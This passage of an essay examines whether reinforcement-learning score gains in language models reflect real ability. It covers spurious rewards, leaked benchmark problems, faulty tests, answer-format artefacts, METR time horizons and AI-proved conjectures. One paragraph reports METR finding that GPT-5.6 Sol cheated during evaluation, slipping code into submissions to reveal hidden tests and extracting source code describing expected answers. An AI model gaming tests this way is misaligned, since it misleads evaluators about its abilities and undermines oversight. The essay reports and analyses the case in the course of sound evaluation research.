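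Anthropic removed much of the supporting analysis from the published report, which makes METR's attribution hard to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

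Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits poorly with nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released this reasoning model in February 2025, well before the late-2025 break, and it already scored ten points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released eight months earlier, at almost the same loss. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was therefore clearly improving Anthropic's models by then, so the explanation requires that it became large enough to change the trend only later. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish has also said that recent gains come in large part from better algorithms as well as from compute, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is evidence against scale alone as the explanation, though a lab could increase its reinforcement learning many times over and stay below that figure.

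The two explanations can also both be true, since one concerns what Anthropic changed and the other how it made the change so quickly. AI agents that write training environments, fix verifiers and run experiments would speed up reinforcement learning in particular, but they could also speed up pretraining. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that much of the past progress in pretraining data looks like work an automated researcher could do, by training small models on different collections of text and keeping the collection that works best.

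The explanations differ most in their predictions. A delayed switch to large-scale reinforcement learning should raise the slope once and then leave it roughly constant, as it did at OpenAI after 2024. Help from AI should grow as the models improve, so the slope should keep rising. Anthropic's record since late 2025 covers about a year, which is too short to tell whether the slope rose once or is still rising.

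## When do scores rise without a matching rise in ability?

Every estimate of how much a change in training objective helped depends on test scores, and a score can rise while the model gets no better at the task. The training data may have included the test questions, the test may be faulty, or the scoring rule may exaggerate the change in the model's answers.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

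*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., June 2025) tested how uninformative a reward can be before RLVR stops working. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model specialized in mathematics, for 300 steps of GRPO with a series of increasingly uninformative rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| An answer earned the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
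|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 points |
| it matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matched a most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it contained anything in an answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, although they carry no information about which answers are right. But the worst rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse, and they did little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, the rewards that didn't use the answer key changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

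Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the untrained model's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers even though it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in plain words. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

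Much of the gain was therefore elicitation, or getting the model to use a method it already had. Correct rewards seem to have taught it something more. With them, the model also used code more often at first, then less often as its reasoning in words improved.

### Had the model seen the problems?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems from May 2025 that Qwen couldn't have seen, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. Qwen had evidently trained on much of MATH-500, so its score there is a poor measure of reasoning.

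Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards steadily raised the model's performance above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these gains faded on the 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

This experiment shows that random rewards cannot replace correct ones on fresh problems. It is weaker evidence that leaked problems caused the gain on MATH-500, because the researchers also changed the kind of mathematics. A change of method, such as switching to Python, can help less with long arithmetic.

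Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the network. They took the MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards. When they restored the weights from before this training in part of layers 18 to 20, the trained model's accuracy on these questions fell from 98% to 86%. The same change made no difference on LiveMathBench. They concluded that these middle layers trigger the recall of stored answers.

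Selecting questions that went from wrong to right assumes part of the conclusion, since real learning would also produce such changes. The untrained model solved 78% of the selected questions in this test, so chance or the test settings must have caused some of the original failures. In a more selective experiment, Yan and colleagues weakened the recall mechanism only when a detector found signs of memorization. This undid 19 of 128 gains on MATH-500 and changed nothing on LiveMathBench or the 2025 AIME. The result is good evidence that recall explains some of the gains, but it doesn't explain the other 109 on MATH-500.

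### How can a random reward change anything?

Leaked problems could explain what the random rewards brought out, but not how the rewards did it. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, so random rewards push every kind of answer up as often as down, and the pushes should cancel. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability.

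Suppose the clipping limit is 20% and a token starts at a probability of 0.5. Once its probability passes 0.6, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones, so the probability drifts back down. The reverse happens below 0.4. A token that is already very likely can't reach the upper limit, as the DAPO team had noticed, so only the lower limit affects it and its probability tends to rise. Clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already strongly favors, whether that is writing Python or reciting a memorized solution. Clipping and leaked problems could therefore both be part of the explanation.

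Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested how the choice of algorithm affects scores by training a model with random rewards. Two algorithms that follow the true gradient of the average reward left the model's mathematics score flat, while PPO and GRPO changed it a lot. GRPO raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO shifted the model toward whichever one it had favored at the start.

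Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without it and could fall with it. Shao and colleagues had found that the gain disappeared over 650 steps when they switched clipping off, though their results without clipping varied widely between seeds. Chen and colleagues calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter, because with random rewards the larger part mostly cancels out over many steps, while a small correction in a constant direction adds up.

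Their own explanation is that random rewards help a model that is already strong on the training problems. Such a model writes few wrong answers for a coin toss to reward. For a group of $G$ answers of which $n_c$ are correct, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or two are correct, so the formula alone doesn't favor strong models. In every case, the expected loss equals the whole signal that a perfect verifier would have provided. The formula can explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why they improve it.

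Chen and colleagues also report gains for a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before its training collapsed. They take this as evidence that leaked problems did not cause the gains. But they also report signs that both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 had been trained on MATH-500 problems.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that leaked problems don't fully explain these gains. Mao and colleagues trained saved versions of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated school-level word problems, which can't have leaked. For the version saved at the end of ordinary pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. After the model read 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points. Mao and colleagues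 think that the extra text gave the model abilities it couldn't yet use reliably, and that almost any training then helped it use them.

The effect of random rewards varied widely across the 12 versions saved during this later stage. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three versions. The most striking results are also the best of many runs. In one experiment, a run climbed from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Choosing the best run by its test score reintroduces the information about correctness that the random rewards had removed.

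In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of the training questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best random-reward run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned any mathematics from random tokens, so it probably learned a more reliable way of answering.

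A simpler explanation for some gains may be that researchers measured the starting point badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported a score for the untrained model well below the official or standardized score. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. The *Spurious Rewards* team, Shao and colleagues, reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a prompt of meaningless filler text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as the coin toss added. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much worse when they wrapped each question in its official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it got without that format.

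Gupta and Joshi call the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) may reconcile some of the results. It finds that surprising results, such as gains from spurious rewards, depend on how well the model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k. Nobody disputes that almost any reward can look useful if a Qwen2.5 model is tested on problems older than the model. Nearly all the training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model, so this affects a large body of research.

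### Tests that reject good code

Software benchmarks have both leaked problems and faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects and runs hidden tests on its fixes. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software engineers had screened 1,699 tasks for flaws, with three people checking each task. By early 2026 the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

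OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so any fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description didn't include. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

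Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Some models passed such tasks, which suggests they had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

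OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task's text for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers, so a second model checked whether its questions had given hints in the strongest cases. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores.

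OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents reviewed the tasks, and a researcher who made the final decisions judged 200 to be broken. Software engineers also reviewed the tasks, five to each, and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

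A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so at least 75 of the passes must be on broken tasks, even if the model solved every sound one. That minimum is 56 using the agents' count of broken tasks and 105 using the engineers' count.

Some of these passes probably came from tests that cover too little and accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69, and the agents in 4.1%, or about 30. Both numbers are below the matching minimum, so models must also have passed tasks with other faults, such as an incomplete description or overly strict tests. The models may have guessed or remembered what those tests required. In February, OpenAI had found some signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, though fewer than on SWE-bench Verified.

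Broken tests can also lower a score. A model that writes a correct fix fails if the tests require a particular design. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than 80.3%.

Even so, broken tasks can't account for the whole rise. The score went from about 170 passes to about 587, a gain of about 417. If the first model had failed all of the roughly 219 broken tasks and the last had passed them all, about 198 of the new passes would still have come from sound tasks, equal to 39% of all sound tasks.

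The earlier audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was better at finding tests that reject correct fixes than tests that accept wrong ones. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it had previously estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%. In February 2026 Epoch AI also upgraded its testing software, including the tools, the computing environment and the limits on how much text a model could use. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly, although neither the models nor the tasks had changed.

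### Finding the answer in the text

A model's score can rise because training teaches it to put its answer where the grading program looks. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. On one question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained with RLVR on mathematics put the letter B in an answer box. Both were right, but a program that looked only in the box counted only the second. On 500 questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with this program and 9.8 points with one that could read the answer in either place.

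Lyu repeated the comparison on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, using four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLVR. The average gain was 22.5 points when programs copied from public code read the answers. It was 4.0 points when a single program read both boxed and plain-text answers, so 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. That share was 77% when language models read the answers instead. The trained models more often put their answers in the box, where the copied programs tended to look first.

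The result depends on the model and the test. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from the format. In mathematics, both versions of the 7-billion-parameter models already boxed nearly all their answers, so formatting probably explains little of the gain from random rewards on MATH-500. The formatting effect still weakens claims that training on mathematics improves performance in other subjects.

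### Smooth gains that look like jumps

Even a fair test with reliable answer extraction can give a misleading picture of a trend. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly show. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that the scoring rule could produce the sudden jump.

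If the steps of a problem succeed independently, the chance of solving it is the product of the chances for each step, as in the experiments on practicing single steps. For a problem with 20 equally hard steps, that chance is p^20, where p is the chance of getting each step right.

| Accuracy on each step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

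Raising accuracy on each step from 70% to 80% barely changes the exact-match score, while raising it from 90% to 98% adds 55 points. If a developer tested only whole problems, the first improvement would look like no progress and the second like a breakthrough. An exact-match score can therefore hide real gains as well as exaggerate them. The second improvement is still real, because the model makes a fifth as many mistakes and someone who needs the complete solution gets it more than five times as often.

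According to Mao and colleagues, researchers still disagree about whether sudden gains in ability count as emergence. A scoring rule can make scores jump without a jump in the underlying skill, but not every jump necessarily arises this way. The steps of a real problem may not be independent, and a model can also learn a new method suddenly.

The same problem affects reward signals. The answers to Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems were long decimals, so a model almost never matched one exactly, and a pass-or-fail reward gave it almost nothing to learn from. They replaced it with partial credit. For an answer $a$ and a correct value $b$, the reward was

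$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. One of the problems has the answer 8586.00036544592. An answer of 8586.5 earns about 0.75, while an exact-match rule would give it nothing. The smoother rule has its own distortion, since an answer of 8686 is off by 100 and still earns 0.49.

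## Which tests can show that a gain is real?

Researchers can catch most of these distortions, but only with more than one test. A fair comparison with the untrained model rules out a badly measured starting point. Testing on new problems rules out memorized answers, and a proof that nobody had found before rules out both. But tests that are harder to fake tend to compare models that differ more, so the best evidence that a gain is real often does little to show which training objective caused it.

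### Matching the comparison

The easiest test is to run the trained and untrained models on the same problems, with the same answer checker, length limit and number of attempts, and with a prompt that suits each model. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce published scores with one standard setup. They gave each model 32 separate attempts at every problem and averaged the results. The table shows the seven models they tested on the 2024 AIME.

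| Model | Published score | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3, 1.5 billion | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris, 7 billion | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO, 32 billion | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Six of the seven published scores were too high, and the average excess was about five points. On other tests, some published scores were too high and others too low. The Nemotron model's published score was nearly nine points too high on Minerva and more than six too low on the 2023 AMC. These comparisons cover only the trained models' scores, so they show how much a score depends on who measured it, but not how much each model improved on its base.

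Some of the variation in scores is due to chance. If a model solves each of 30 problems 40% of the time, the standard error of its score from one attempt at each is about 9 points. Averaging over 32 attempts per problem reduces this to 1.6 points. Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and sampling settings shift scores on these exams by 3 to 5 points either way, and repeating the training adds more variation.

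One proposal sets a minimum standard for any claim that RLVR improved a model. Researchers should give the two models being compared the same number of attempts, plot accuracy against that number, and report the mean and spread over at least three seeds. They should also screen the test for leaked problems and include at least one test without them. If a language model grades the answers, it should grade the same answers under several prompts.

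The standard also requires a count of unanswered questions, because a model can raise its score by guessing more. On a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same family and size, trained with reinforcement learning, left 63. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1%, respectively. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 of 3,000 questions and gets 17% right, then starts attempting the rest and gets 10% of those right. Its overall score rises from 5.7% to 12.3% without any gain in knowledge. A version trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers also stopped declining to answer, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

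Matched conditions don't remove leaked problems. Both models may have seen them, and training can make a memorized answer easier to bring out.

### Problems newer than the model

A problem written after the developer collected the training data can't have leaked into it. Researchers can check older problems by giving a model the first part of each one and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word, as Wu and colleagues did with MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each AIME problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 from 2024 word for word and none of the 30 from 2025. Llama 3.1 8B completed none from either year.

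The length of the opening affects the result. Given the first 80%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 problems from 2024 and 5 from 2025, and even Llama completed 3 from 2025. Many exam problems probably end with a predictable request, such as one for the sum of two numbers, which is a good reason for the minimum standard to require several lengths. To check whether Qwen models are simply better at finishing any text, Tu and colleagues also ran a control on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% of the questions and a Llama model 19.9%, so general skill at completing text probably doesn't explain the wide gap between the two families on MATH-500.

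A gain that appears on an old test but not on a new one suggests that the model recalled answers, as with Qwen's gains from random rewards. But the new test may be harder. Generated problems help because researchers can make as many as they need at a chosen difficulty. On Wu and colleagues' random arithmetic problems, the untrained Qwen models' accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps grew, as expected if they were calculating rather than recalling answers.

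However, generated problems tend to be narrow, and a new exam is no longer a clean test once a model's training data includes it. The word-for-word check also misses problems that leaked in paraphrase.

### Tasks the training left out

A model that has learned a general skill should improve on tasks that its training didn't include. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by changing the rules of a task after training. In one task, a model combined four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model followed written directions through a city, using compass directions in training and left and right in the test. SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same version of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and used equal computation.

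| Task with new rules | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The evidence against SFT is stronger than the evidence for reinforcement learning, which added only 3.5 points on the card game. After SFT, the navigation score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, but the model seems more likely to have kept giving compass directions than to have forgotten how to navigate.

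Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried the gain over to other subjects. Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning improved its performance on other kinds of task, while SFT often damaged its general abilities.

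That result may not hold for other models, since mathematics training lowered a Google model's planning score in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Lyu found that some apparent transfer is only a change in answer format. Transfer can also fail within a single skill. Tu and colleagues cite IFBench, which tests instruction following with 58 constraints that models haven't trained on. It shows that models overfit to the few constraints that developers usually check.

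Transfer tests are good at separating a general skill from a habit that suits one benchmark. But they usually rely on short questions with known answers, and a gain on such questions may not help anyone do a job.

### Work timed against people

METR measures models in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, have a model attempt all the tasks, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

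$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 27 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 20% of the time on tasks of 108 hours.

In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, an increase that no change of answer format could produce.

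The report's full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. In February, METR (2026) noted that its original tasks had mostly taken people 8 hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. With few long tasks, the estimates become imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and notes that METR often had to guess the human times for the longest tasks. Analysis choices also matter more near the top of the range, where correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

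Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Training against automatic tests may have taught the model to look for ways to cheat, though METR also suspects that its own prompts affect the rate.

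Because a program scores these tasks, a successful run may still produce work that nobody would accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after feedback. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six newer models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the company sets for employees.

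OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents succeed on tasks from the company's own research. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's formula to the two October figures gives a horizon of about 2.4 hours, less than a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks.

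Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models can do. At a success rate of 80%, he estimates the real horizon inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than a projection from benchmark scores. But METR bases its horizons on how long generally skilled people take, and an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. That difference alone could explain most of the gap at 50% success, but would leave about a threefold gap at 80%. The OpenAI figures still show improvement, as METR's do, with success on the longer tasks more than doubling in seven months.

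Success also varied a lot by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Results on METR's open-ended tasks were similarly uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by models to be useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This pattern would be expected if rewards mainly improve performance on tasks a program can check, but METR's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

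A randomized experiment avoids some of these problems because it measures what people can get done with a model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task. The two models also differ in everything from pretraining to post-training, so even a perfect version of the experiment could not show how much of the gain came from a new objective.

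### Problems no one had solved

A leaked answer can't raise a score on a problem that nobody has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, examines the 100 open mathematical problems that papers mention most often. It reports that 32 of them were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

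AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a rough baseline. Using conjectures listed on Wikipedia, it estimated that half of notable conjectures are still open after about 100 years. At that rate, 100 problems would yield about 0.35 solutions in six months, and the recent pace is about 90 times faster. The 100 problems differ from the Wikipedia list, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its list, but no plausible correction would account for a 90-fold difference.

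Proof checkers remove the other usual doubts. On November 20, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. Unlike an AIME answer, a complete formal proof can't be guessed. A badly prompted baseline doesn't matter either, because nobody had solved the problem before.

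A lab might still attempt thousands of problems and announce only the easy ones. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published solutions to 372 of them, or 9%. Of those, 127 came with machine-checked code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used about three hours' worth of computation per solution. Solving 9% of such a list is remarkable, but OpenAI didn't say which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell where its limits are. The Riemann hypothesis is a better test because it is less open to this kind of selection. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people had named it as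 a test decades in advance, so nobody picked it afterwards for turning out to be easy.

Even when a model can't have seen a finished solution, it may have seen the ideas behind one. After OpenAI published its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. The company denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. People also contribute to some results. Alpöge, for example, describes guiding Claude toward the right setting before it pulled ahead of him. Epoch AI, which keeps a benchmark of 50 unsolved problems, counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It refused to count a solution whose human collaborators said they couldn't separate their reasoning from the model's.

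None of this shows which training objective is responsible. Proofs that a program can check are an ideal reward signal, so RLVR is an obvious candidate. But OpenAI's Pachocki credits his company's results mainly to a lower pretraining loss, and the models also think for hours and sometimes work in teams. To separate these causes, a lab would have to train one base model with two different objectives and give both versions the same number of attempts at the same open problems. A large difference in results would then be hard to explain by anything but the objective. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison, and its list of 372 successes can't replace one.

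Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the first of these results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. An existence proof doesn't show how often a model succeeds, or whether the ability extends to work that machines can't check.

### An invented claim, test by test

Suppose a developer announces that a new reward for mathematics raises a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition problems from 40% to 55%. The table shows what an independent team might find after adding a third model, trained from the same base for just as long but with ordinary answer checking as its reward. Without this third model, nobody can tell how much of the gain is due to the new reward and how much any reasonable reward would have produced.

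| Measurement | Untrained | Ordinary reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 40 | not tested | 55 |
| Same conditions, three training runs | 44 | 48 | 54 |
| 2,000 new problems | 30 | 33 | 37 |
| Science questions, announced answer reader | 42 | 50 | 51 |
| Science questions, better answer reader | 51 | 52 | 52 |

The developer had tested the untrained model in a chat format that was new to it, which lowered its score by four points. It had also reported the best of its saved versions of the trained model, which raised the reported score by one point. Under equal conditions, the trained model gains 10 points over the untrained one. The ordinary reward accounts for 4 of those points and the new reward adds the other 6. If the three runs with the new reward scored 53, 54 and 55, and the three with the ordinary reward scored 47, 48 and 49, the 95% interval for the new reward's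 contribution is about 4 to 8 points.

On new problems the lead over the ordinary reward shrinks to 4 points. With 2,000 problems and one attempt at each, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so the lead is probably real. On a 30-problem exam the standard error would be about 12 points, and a 4-point lead could easily be chance. When each model gets 64 attempts at each new problem, the untrained one catches up, so most of the gain comes from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve.

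The gain on science questions disappears when a better program reads the answers, so there is no sign of transfer. The two hardest tests, time horizons and open conjectures, are of little use here. A time horizon with an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 can't reveal a difference of four points. If the new model proved an open conjecture and the one with the ordinary reward didn't, that would be weak evidence for the new reward, because a single success would fall to the new model half the time if the two were equally able. Good evidence would take something like five successes to none, a split that equally able models would produce about 3% of the time.

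The developer can still claim that its reward adds about four points on new mathematics problems, compared with the same amount of training using ordinary answer checking.
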